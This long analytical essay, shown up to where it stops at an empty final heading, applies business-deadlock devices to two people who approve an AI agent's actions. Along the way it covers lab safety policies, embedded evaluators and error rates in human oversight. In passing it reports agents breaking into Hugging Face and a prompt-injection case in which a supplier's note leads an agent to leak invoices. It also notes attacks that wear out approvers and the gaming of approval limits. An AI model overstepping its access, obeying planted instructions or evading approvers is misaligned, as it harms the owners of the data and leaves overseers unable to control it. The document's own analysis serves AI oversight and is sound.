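A clause that nobody uses can still change what the owners agree to. Without the clause, Birch wouldn't sell its half for less than $200 million, its value during the deadlock. Alder wouldn't pay more than $300 million, because that would leave it with $200 million. They could agree on any price in between, and may argue for a long time about which. With the clause, either can get $250 million by sending a notice, so neither should accept less. That leaves only one price, and they may as well agree on it and save the legal fees. Brooks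 and colleagues suggest that the clause may also get reluctant owners to negotiate, and that some of them will settle the dispute and stay together.

The same reasoning works against a weaker owner. If Birch can raise only $150 million, Alder can threaten to name a price of $151 million, and Birch has to take almost any offer above that. Without the clause, Birch could have done nothing and kept its $200 million half of the deadlocked business. The clause removes that option, which was Birch's best protection. If Alder also started the quarrel, the clause rewards it for manufacturing a deadlock, even if no one sends a notice.

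Managerial ability also matters when an owner threatens to use the clause. If Alder is the better manager, the least Birch can expect under the clause is $201 million if Alder gives notice first, or $249 million if Birch does. Without the clause, Birch might have held out for as much as $300 million. A less able owner therefore gives up the chance of a high price for a quick exit, and should at least insist on naming the price itself.

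### One owner leaves

None of these procedures resolves the owners' dispute on its merits. If Alder and Birch used one, the packaging plant would get its second production line if Alder bought out Birch, but probably not if Birch bought out Alder. The outcome would depend on who named the price, what each thought the plant was worth and how much each could borrow. Even the owner who sends the notice can't be sure of the result. Fleischer and Schneider point out that an owner who had decided to leave may have to become the sole owner instead.

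The clause ends the deadlock for good because only one owner remains. That owner buys out the other and can then make every decision alone, such as whether to build a production line. If two approvers of an AI system could ever buy each other out in this way, the one who stayed could let the system act without the other's agreement.

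## Who approves AI decisions today and what happens when they disagree

Organisations that make or use AI systems have rules about who must agree before a system acts or goes on sale. These rules seldom leave two equals stuck the way Alder and Birch were. Some let a single refusal stop the action, and others let one person overrule everyone else. The table compares an EU law with the internal rules of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

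| Decision | Who must consent | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a remote biometric match in the EU | Two people who check it separately | No action |
| Approving the risks of Anthropic's models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy has no rule |
| The same, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks from other companies' models | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well | No approval, and no procedure for settling the dispute |
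| Releasing an OpenAI model | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names | The chief executive can overrule the advisers, and the board can reverse the decision |

### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule that two people must agree. It covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, usually by comparing a face on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

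The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the same passage, both checkers can come from one organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system.

The article doesn't mention disagreement, but its wording means that the organisation can't act on a match if only one of the two checkers confirms it. As with a tied vote, the default is not to act, which favours the person on camera. If a stadium lawfully uses the system to spot banned fans, a fan the checkers disagree about gets in, even if he is banned. The lawmakers evidently thought it worse to stop an innocent person than to miss a real match.

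The article requires two people to agree to act on a match, but not to stop the system. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. It is therefore clear that one person can stop the system, whereas this was unclear for the AI agent working on the database.

Two checkers are not required for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This exception may matter more than the rule, because police forces and border agencies are probably the main users of this technology. But the exception must come from a law, so an officer cannot invoke it alone.

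The rule is also not yet in force, so it is too early to know how often two checkers will disagree. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that year's amendments moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

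### Asking a third checker

The words "at least two" allow a third person to check a match when the first two disagree. How much this matters depends on how often the checkers make mistakes. Suppose each checker confirms 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of correct ones, independently of the other. The two then disagree about 18% of matches. The table shows the results of four procedures.

| Procedure | False matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed |
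|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 90% |
| Two checkers, both must confirm | 1% | 81% |
| A third checker decides if the first two disagree | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Ask up to five people until two confirm | 8.1% | Almost 100% |

A third checker recovers most of the correct matches that a second checker would have blocked, but nearly triples the number of false matches. Asking up to five people brings false matches almost back to the level of a single checker. Read literally, the article might allow this, since two people would have confirmed the match in the end. An organisation that wants the protection of a second opinion should fix the number of checkers in advance and keep the third from learning which of the first two said yes.

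Real checkers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both checkers see the same picture and the same suggestion from the software, and the article warns that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. If the second checker copies the first half of the time, the pair will confirm 5.5% of false matches instead of 1%, and their disagreements will fall from 18% to 9%. A pair that rarely disagrees may therefore be very accurate, or one of them may not really be checking.

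### Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, leaves decisions about catastrophic risks from its models to two people who may well disagree. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. The two decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for developing and releasing models, as they did under earlier versions.

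The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer thinks the safeguards are too weak. The policy seems to give each of them a veto, because the officer's listed duties include approving relevant development and release decisions. The model would then stay unreleased, much as the packaging plant's new production line stayed unbuilt.

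That reading is less reassuring if one of the two can replace the other. The policy does not cover who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. A chief executive who could name a new officer would have the last word, though using that power would be embarrassing. The tie-breaking director at Giant Food was much harder to remove.

The default is even less clear for a model that is already on sale. A Risk Report covers all the models the company has publicly released by a given date. If the officer refuses to approve a report that covers a model customers have used for two months, the policy does not require the company to withdraw the model. As with the North Carolina grocers, each side could claim that the other was proposing a change.

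#### When the board and the Trust must agree

The two executives normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they have decided. (The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors.) But the company might argue that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

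Under the July text, the company must publish extra analysis if industry-wide risk is high and it relies even partly on this argument, but it needs the extra approvals only if the argument plays a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes the approvals as necessary when the decision is partly based on such an argument. People could easily disagree over whether the argument's role is major, and so over whether the board has to approve at all.

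The officer is responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer probably classifies the argument. If the two executives agree, they can keep the decision to themselves by relying mainly on another justification. This resembles splitting a project to stay under a spending limit, but it is harder to do unnoticed because the board and the Trust receive the report and the internal criticism of it soon after the decision.

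The extra approvals also make a deadlock more likely. The board might approve a report that the Trust rejects, and there is no procedure for resolving the disagreement. A deadlock favors whoever prefers not to go ahead. Anthropic has probably accepted this drawback on purpose, because it would otherwise be justifying a serious risk by pointing to its competitors.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If both executives must support a proposal, the officer can block an amendment that would remove the officer's own veto.

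#### Getting an outside opinion

Some of the policy's other powers let one person or body start something that nobody can stop. For models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic must get an outside review if the public version of the Risk Report leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that it does. The Trust can also ask for a review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect in April, introduced these two Trust powers (Anthropic, 2026).

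The reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither their organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also intends to avoid reviewers who depend entirely on work from AI companies.

But the reviewers only comment on the report, which they receive within a week of the board and the Trust. The company asks them to publish their views within 30 days, so criticism could appear up to 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the executives made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust look at the report. Even then, the reviewers would not settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, although a critical review would make the officer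 harder to overrule.

Employees and an outside reviewer can also apply pressure. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

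### OpenAI's advisers cannot hold up a decision

OpenAI has avoided deadlock by giving the decision to one person. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. If its members disagree, the chair decides for the group.

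The group's recommendation then goes to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. If the advisers object, the chief executive can accept the risk and release the model anyway. The advisers' consent doesn't affect the result, just as Birch's vote didn't when Alder had the casting vote.

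The leadership also appoints the chair and members to one-year terms, which it can renew. An adviser who wants another term has some reason not to challenge the leadership. But the effect may be small, because the group has no votes to trade and its members probably care about the company's reputation.

The board has final authority and can reverse the leadership's decision or require a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But an objection from the advisers does not automatically send a decision to the board, and the framework sets no waiting period before a release. The board can withdraw a model after release, but that does not undo what people have already done with it.

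OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a rule about competitors. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, but they do not require the board's advance approval.

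OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, keeps the same arrangement for releases, but the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. The framework does not specify whether they could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved, so the directors and the chief executive may still be able to block each other, or at least argue about whether they can.

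#### Who slowed the new model?

Outsiders cannot always tell who made a decision. In July 2026, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. In early August, the company slowed its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks was at or near the framework's Critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who decided this.

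Dividing responsibility by subject has the same weakness as dividing casting votes by subject. If the person responsible for biological risk is satisfied and the person responsible for cyber risk is not, neither has the whole picture, so someone above them has to weigh the two judgments. Under the framework, that is the chief executive. The August decision shows that the company can restrain itself, but not whether a subordinate's warning would have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

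The rules are also changing. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting them, with models already approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is an awkward time to change the rules, as it would be for co-owners to draft a deadlock clause after their first tied vote.

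### Outside assessors who can only report

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic had just made the same pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for a first phase. The division of work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is as follows:

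- **Apollo Research** tests whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** makes two assessments, of the models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and of the monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
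- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds.

None of these jobs includes a vote on whether to train or release a model. If OpenAI's advisers and chief executive disagreed, an assessor could supply evidence but could not make the decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and publication. The dispute resolution protocol presumably covers disputes between OpenAI and an assessor, not disputes inside the company over a release.

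*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo published. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

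The rule is stricter for what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can therefore block publication of some evidence, but readers can still learn that something is missing.

Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These are factual claims that an outsider can in principle check. Nobody has asked the assessors to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

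Critics have mostly objected to limits on the assessors' access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise.

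OpenAI says the assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi thinks the four organisations are good choices and the work is valuable, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems fair. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets from outsiders, but these assessors would make poor tie-breakers even if they had a vote, because OpenAI would be one side of the dispute and it decides what they can see.

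### More actions than two people can check

Risk Reports and model releases come a few times a year, so a handful of senior people can discuss each one. AI agents act far more often. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform.

Suppose each of those agents asked for permission once an hour, and two people each spent one minute on every request. Checking would take 60,000 minutes an hour, so the company would need 1,000 people on duty at all times. If the pairs disagreed about only 1% of requests, there would be 300 disputes an hour. A single pair could cope if one request in a thousand reached them, which would be 30 an hour. But then the person or software that picks those requests would have more influence than either approver, because the other 29,970 would go ahead without either approver seeing them.

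Checking afterwards is not much easier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers who investigated, two from METR and one from another non-profit, had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. At eight hours a day each, they had 144 hours in total, or about seven seconds per message or file.

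The researchers may have read some of the material elsewhere, but could not have read it all carefully. They acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

Two approvers who read the same AI summary may agree because both accepted its mistakes, as can happen when two checkers look at the same software suggestion. If they use different AI systems, they may disagree only because the summaries differ, and might argue at length before either opens the original record.

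## How each device would work between two human approvers of an AI system

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and the head of operations and the head of safety must both approve any action that could affect customers. The agent sends them 500 requests a day. Most are routine, such as restarting a program or giving an employee access to a folder, but in one the agent asks to take a database offline for three hours to close a security hole.

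Each head can block the other, as Alder and Birch can, but the heads have no shares to sell. Neither can properly pay the other for consent, so they have no equivalent of the deal in which Alder pays Birch $5 million. They could trade approvals, with each waving through the requests that matter to the other, but the company would then be little safer than with one approver. Unlike Alder and Birch, they have an employer with authority over both.

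Two human approvers have much less time for each decision than two owners. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed. The median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, and 33 seconds with a fuller display that linked the action to the agent's earlier steps. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests a day would take each approver about 4.6 hours, before the two discussed any of them.

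The heads also rely on a written brief for each request, and the agent itself may have written it. Even an accurate brief can mislead. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only the last step cannot tell that it breaks the user's rule.

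### A model of two fallible approvers

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations by the mistakes they make when their members are fallible. In the model, each person judges whether a project is good or bad and tells the others only yes or no. Requiring two people to approve a project stops more bad projects, but also more good ones, than letting either one approve it alone.

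Suppose the heads are as fallible as the two checkers of biometric matches, so that each independently approves 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. They would then disagree on 18% of requests, or 90 a day. The table compares ways of handling those 90 requests. Its last column assumes that one head approves everything, out of laziness or on purpose, while the other still judges properly.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved if one head always says yes |
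|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 1% | 81% | 10% |
| One head has a casting vote | 10% | 90% | 10%, or 100% if that head has the casting vote |
| A coin toss settles ties | 10% | 90% | 55% |
| An independent third person settles ties | 2.8% | 97.2% | 19% |
| Ties go to two new people, who must both approve | 1.2% | 95.6% | 10.9% |
| Either head may approve | 19% | 99% | 100% |

A third person approves one in ten of the bad requests on which the two heads split, which adds 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 to the 0.01 that both heads approve, for a total of 0.028. When both heads are honest, a casting vote and a coin toss have the same error rate as each other, but nobody controls the coin.

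If 20 of the 500 daily requests are bad, requiring both heads to agree lets through about one bad request every five days but refuses 91 good ones a day. A casting vote lets through two bad requests a day. An independent third person lets through about one every two days and refuses only 13 good requests a day.

On average, 3.6 of the 90 tied requests are bad. That is 4%, the same share as among all requests, so in this model a tie doesn't change the chance that a request is good. Whether to approve tied requests therefore depends on how much a good request is worth and how much a bad one costs. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation should accept a split decision if its expected value is positive, and that a request the first reviewer approves then needs no second review. If a good request is worth $1,000, approving all ties pays only if a bad request costs less than $24,000, because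 there are 24 good requests for every bad one. If an independent third person also approves, the chance that the request is bad falls to about 0.5%, and the limit rises to $216,000.

Real approvers may make many more mistakes than this. The volunteers in the experiment approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24% with the fuller display. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with the fuller display, 86% compared with 92%. If two such people judged independently, a pair using the conventional prompt would approve 30% of unsafe requests. A third vote would raise this to 57%, slightly more than one person alone, because adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority worse. With the fuller display, a pair would approve 6% of unsafe requests, or 15% with a third vote.

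These figures for pairs are inferred, since each volunteer decided alone. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who see a bad request only once or twice an hour may be less alert. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When Hossain and colleagues compared their display with a plain chronological log of the same facts, they could not rule out that the display made no difference to unsafe approvals.

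### When approvers make the same mistake

The results for two or three voters assume that they judge independently. If the third person copies the head of operations half the time, the three approve bad requests with probability 0.064 instead of 0.028. This is halfway to giving the head of operations a casting vote, though the third person may not notice that they are copying.

Breast screening offers evidence on how much a second reviewer copies the first. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and others arbitrate if the two disagree about whether to call her back for tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million cases in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When the first reader wanted a woman called back, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they could not see the first opinion and in 33.0% if they could.

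If second readers copied one call-back in seven, the drop would be about this size. If the second of two approvers copied the first that often, the pair would let through 2.3% of bad requests instead of 1%. The effect of copying is uncertain because the study did not randomise whether the first opinion was hidden, and screening centres differed in other ways.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in a Scottish service agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did. It found no sign that this harmed the service's results, but its data did not include cancers that appeared between screenings. So if the head of operations has been at the company for twenty years and the head of safety arrived last spring, it seems sensible for both to vote before either sees the other's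 answer.

Hiding the votes doesn't help if both approvers read the same misleading brief. Suppose 5% of bad requests come with a brief so convincing that everyone who reads it approves. Two approvers would then let through 6% of bad requests, and adding a third person to break ties would raise this to 7.7%. Even a hundred approvers who all had to agree could not get below 5%. Sah and Stiglitz argue that enough fallible people in the right arrangement can approach perfect decisions and that only the cost prevents it, but this holds only if the people's mistakes are independent.

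Attackers could also produce such briefs deliberately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear approvers out with requests or present harmless-looking summaries to people who trust the software too much.

Labelling AI-written briefs may help approvers catch errors in them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists first opinions that came from either a colleague or an AI system. The odds that a radiologist would correct a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The radiologists corrected 19% of errors when they knew the source of the first opinion and 14% when they did not. But they could look at the mammogram themselves, and an approver who doubts a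 brief needs something similar to check it against, such as a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. Suspicion can also do harm, as the radiologists dismissed thirteen correct AI findings.

### Refusing by default

If a tie means refusal, the two approvers always get a result, and neither can make the agent act without the other's approval. An approver who wants no action can block it by refusing, and doesn't need to manufacture a deadlock. This rule suits actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records.

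Refusal is a poor default when doing nothing is dangerous. While the two heads argue about the database, the security hole stays open. Some breast-screening programmes use the opposite default and call a woman back if either reader wants to. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screening examinations, adding a second reader on these terms raised cancers found from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or about six or seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Many people would accept this because missing a cancer is much worse than having an unnecessary test.

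The heads can choose a different default for each type of request. Often there is a third option, a smaller action that both accept until they decide. For the database, the agent could block connections from outside the company until the two heads agree on a time for the repair. Either head should be able to stop the agent, but for work such as moving data between servers, "stop" should mean finishing the current step and then waiting, because halting partway through a step could lose data.

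The two approvers could also write rules in advance so that fewer requests reach them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how easily somebody can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly proposes limits on an agent's spending and access to data, with human approval only for unusual requests.

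In one experiment, people who wrote such rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of an AI agent's overreach than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The rule-writing group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133.

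Two heads would probably choose "ask" even more often, because it lets them avoid an argument while they write the rules. The same disagreement then causes a tie when a decision is needed, perhaps in the middle of the night. A rule saves them time only if it commits both of them to an answer.

If the default in an emergency is to act, engineers who want something done quickly will call it an emergency, and the agent may learn to do the same. The heads should therefore agree on a list of emergencies in advance, and treat a request as ordinary if either of them thinks it is not on the list.

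### Casting votes and coin tosses

A casting vote for either head settles all 90 ties at once, but the company then makes the same mistakes that head would make alone. As with the owners, the casting vote matters only when its holder wants to act. The head of safety is often more cautious, but in the database dispute the head of safety wants to act and the head of operations refuses.

A narrow casting vote could therefore deal with dangerous refusals. For example, the head of safety might have one for closing security holes if the agent can reverse the change and the outage lasts no more than three hours. If such cases make up a tenth of all requests, the share of bad requests approved rises from 1% to 1.9%. Under the EU's merger guidance, a casting vote gives its holder less control if it covers few subjects or can be used only after long attempts at reconciliation, though approvers of an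 AI system seldom have time for such attempts. Somebody should check that the agent does not split a six-hour outage into two three-hour ones to stay within the limit.

Another option is to limit each approver to, say, ten casting votes a month. This limits how often one person can act alone but not how much harm each vote can do, so the casting vote should cover only actions that the agent can reverse.

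Rotating the casting vote works less well for two approvers than for co-owners. If the head of operations has it on Tuesdays, engineers who want a doubtful request approved will soon learn to send it on a Tuesday. The company could instead draw lots for the casting vote after both heads have voted, which amounts to tossing a coin.

A coin toss always produces a decision and gives neither approver control. It is quite fair when both approvers are honest, but one who always says yes has a good chance of getting a bad request through (55% in the table). Resubmitting the request improves the odds, because a request that ties three times has an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of the three tosses. To prevent this, the system would have to recognise a reworded request as the same one, which may be difficult. A coin toss is best for harmless choices, such as which of two equally good nights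 to use for maintenance.

### Short ladders

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, people can say only yes or no, but the two heads can also explain their reasons. The head of safety may know that criminals are already using the security hole, and the head of operations may know that a large customer runs its payroll tonight. Once they have shared this, they may agree to do the work at three in the morning.

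A short ladder could work as follows:

1. Each head votes without seeing the other's vote.
2. If they disagree, each sends the other a one-sentence reason, and they have ten minutes to change their votes. A head who switches records which fact changed their mind.
3. If they still disagree, a senior manager on call decides within fifteen minutes. If the manager doesn't answer, the default applies.

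The record in the second step should make it harder for either head to give way out of politeness, and would let the company check later whether one of them nearly always gives way.

The heads cannot do this for every tie. Holding 90 five-minute conversations a day would take each of them seven and a half hours, on top of the time they spend reading requests. Ladders are practical for perhaps a handful of important ties a day, after rules and defaults have settled the others.

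This ladder always produces a result, but the manager makes the final decision. The manager has less power than a casting vote would give either head, because the manager cannot approve anything that both heads refuse. That may still be too much power if only one of the heads reports to the manager. A head who expects the manager's support has no reason to compromise in the ten minutes before the dispute is escalated, and may refuse reasonable conditions so that it goes to the manager.

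Mediation would take too long for a single request, but the approvers could meet with a mediator every month or two to agree on rules for the kinds of request that cause the most ties. An hour with a mediator would be justified if it settled a rule for two hundred future requests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents acting for several parties will need ways for those parties to negotiate and to consent as a group.

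### Neutrals drawn at random

Suppose the company trains twenty employees from other departments, and the system sends each tie to one of them at random. Each would get four or five ties a day, which would take a little over twenty minutes at five minutes per tie. Nobody can lobby the neutral in advance because nobody knows who it will be. If the neutrals judge independently, this gives the 2.8% and 97.2% in the table, and no single person gains lasting control. The neutrals should see the arguments but not which head made them, since they may otherwise defer to the more senior one.

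Neutrals can also have a career interest in how they vote. Danzansky, the tie-breaking director in *Lehrman v. Cohen*, voted for his own lucrative contract. An employee whose next promotion depends on the head of operations has a similar conflict of interest, though the reward at any one time is much smaller. The company could choose neutrals from outside both heads' departments and keep individual votes confidential from both heads, while letting an auditor see them.

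A neutral also makes it easier for a head to be careless. If a refusal is final, the head of operations has some reason to read a request before approving it, because only the head of safety could then stop a bad one. With a neutral to settle disagreements, approving everything feels safer. But if the head of operations does that, a bad request needs a yes from either the head of safety or the neutral, so it passes 19% of the time, compared with 10% without a neutral.

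The problem would not show in the number of ties, which would fall from 90 a day to 66 and might look like progress. The company could detect the problem by occasionally sending the heads requests it knows are bad, and blocking the action whatever they answer.

Sending ties to two neutrals who must both agree is much safer than sending them to one. Even if one head approves everything, only 10.9% of bad requests pass. This refuses a few more good requests and takes more time, since the second neutral must read every request the first approves. On the figures above, the neutrals would make about 168 checks a day instead of 90. That might be too many for routine work but not for actions that the agent cannot undo.

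### Final offers and shotgun clauses

Final-offer arbitration is of little use for a yes-or-no question, but many disputes between approvers are partly about the conditions for approval. LangChain, a programming tool described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), already lets a person edit an action as well as approve or reject it.

For the database, the head of safety might propose starting at eleven tonight. The head of operations might propose three in the morning, with outside connections blocked until then. A neutral would choose one of the proposals without changing it. If the heads' uncertainty about the neutral's preferred starting time has a standard deviation of an hour, the formula for final offers gives proposals about two and a half hours apart. The heads would probably settle many of these disputes themselves after writing down their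 proposals.

The method gives a quick decision and leaves neither head in control, but it assumes that both want the action to happen in some form. A head who opposes it altogether could propose conditions that nobody can meet, so the neutral should ignore any proposal that the agent could not carry out within, say, a day. The heads should also agree beforehand on types of request that can still be refused outright. The software must make sure that the agent carries out the winning version. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one a person approved, and their design checks the action again if its details change after the review.

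A shotgun clause has no direct equivalent, because the heads have no shares to price and their jobs belong to the employer. The nearest substitute is for one head to divide the work and the other to choose. The head of operations could sort all types of request into two lists, and the head of safety would pick the list to control alone. Each type of request would then have only one approver, so the two heads could no longer deadlock.

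However, dividing the requests also ends joint approval, so each head would let through 10% of the bad requests on their own list. The division may also be unfair, because the person who divides the work can exploit what they know about the other. If the head of safety cares most about customer data, the head of operations can put customer data on one list and everything else on the other. The head of safety will choose customer data, leaving the head of operations in control of everything else. An approver could also resign, but that would leave the other in sole control until the company hired a replacement. It is hard to think of a case where two approvers should use this device.

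### An AI tie-breaker

An AI system could settle 90 ties a day, each within seconds, at any hour. It would always produce a decision, and neither head could sway it by offering a promotion. But somebody chooses the system, writes its instructions and decides when to update it. If that person works for the head of operations, the head of operations has something close to a casting vote.

The AI tie-breaker may also share the agent's mistakes, particularly if both use the same underlying model. The agent only requests actions it has already judged to be good. If the tie-breaker always agrees with the agent, any request that one head approves will go ahead. This is the last rule in the table, under which 19% of bad requests are approved. The company would in effect have replaced "both must approve" with "either may approve", though its written procedure would still appear to require a majority.

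There is more evidence on using AI as one of the two voters and having people settle the ties. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system in the records of about 45,600 women at two English centres, and had pairs of people arbitrate the disputed cases. The overall results were at least about as good as with two human readers, and people had half as many mammograms to read. But arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. The larger increase would turn the 90 daily ties between the two heads into 218. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a similar change raised the number of arbitration readings by 60% but reduced the readers' total time by about a third.

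The human arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of those cases, the original screening had missed the cancer and doctors found it only later. In any arrangement where people judge an AI's vote, they will tend to overrule it when it is right but they cannot see why, so the company loses some of the value of the extra opinion.

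AI or other software may be more useful as an additional veto than as a tie-breaker. Hossain and colleagues also built a program that records what an agent actually does, traces where each file came from and compares the result with the user's rules. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5%, with little harm to legitimate work. If such a program checked every request after the people had voted, and its misses were independent of theirs, the share of bad requests that get past two heads and a neutral would fall from 2.8% to about 0.3%.

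This kind of veto cannot approve anything the people refused. Whoever controls the program can obstruct the company but cannot use the program to make the agent act. The program would also refuse some good requests, so the heads need a way to override it, which should require both of them.

### Concentrated power and slow approval

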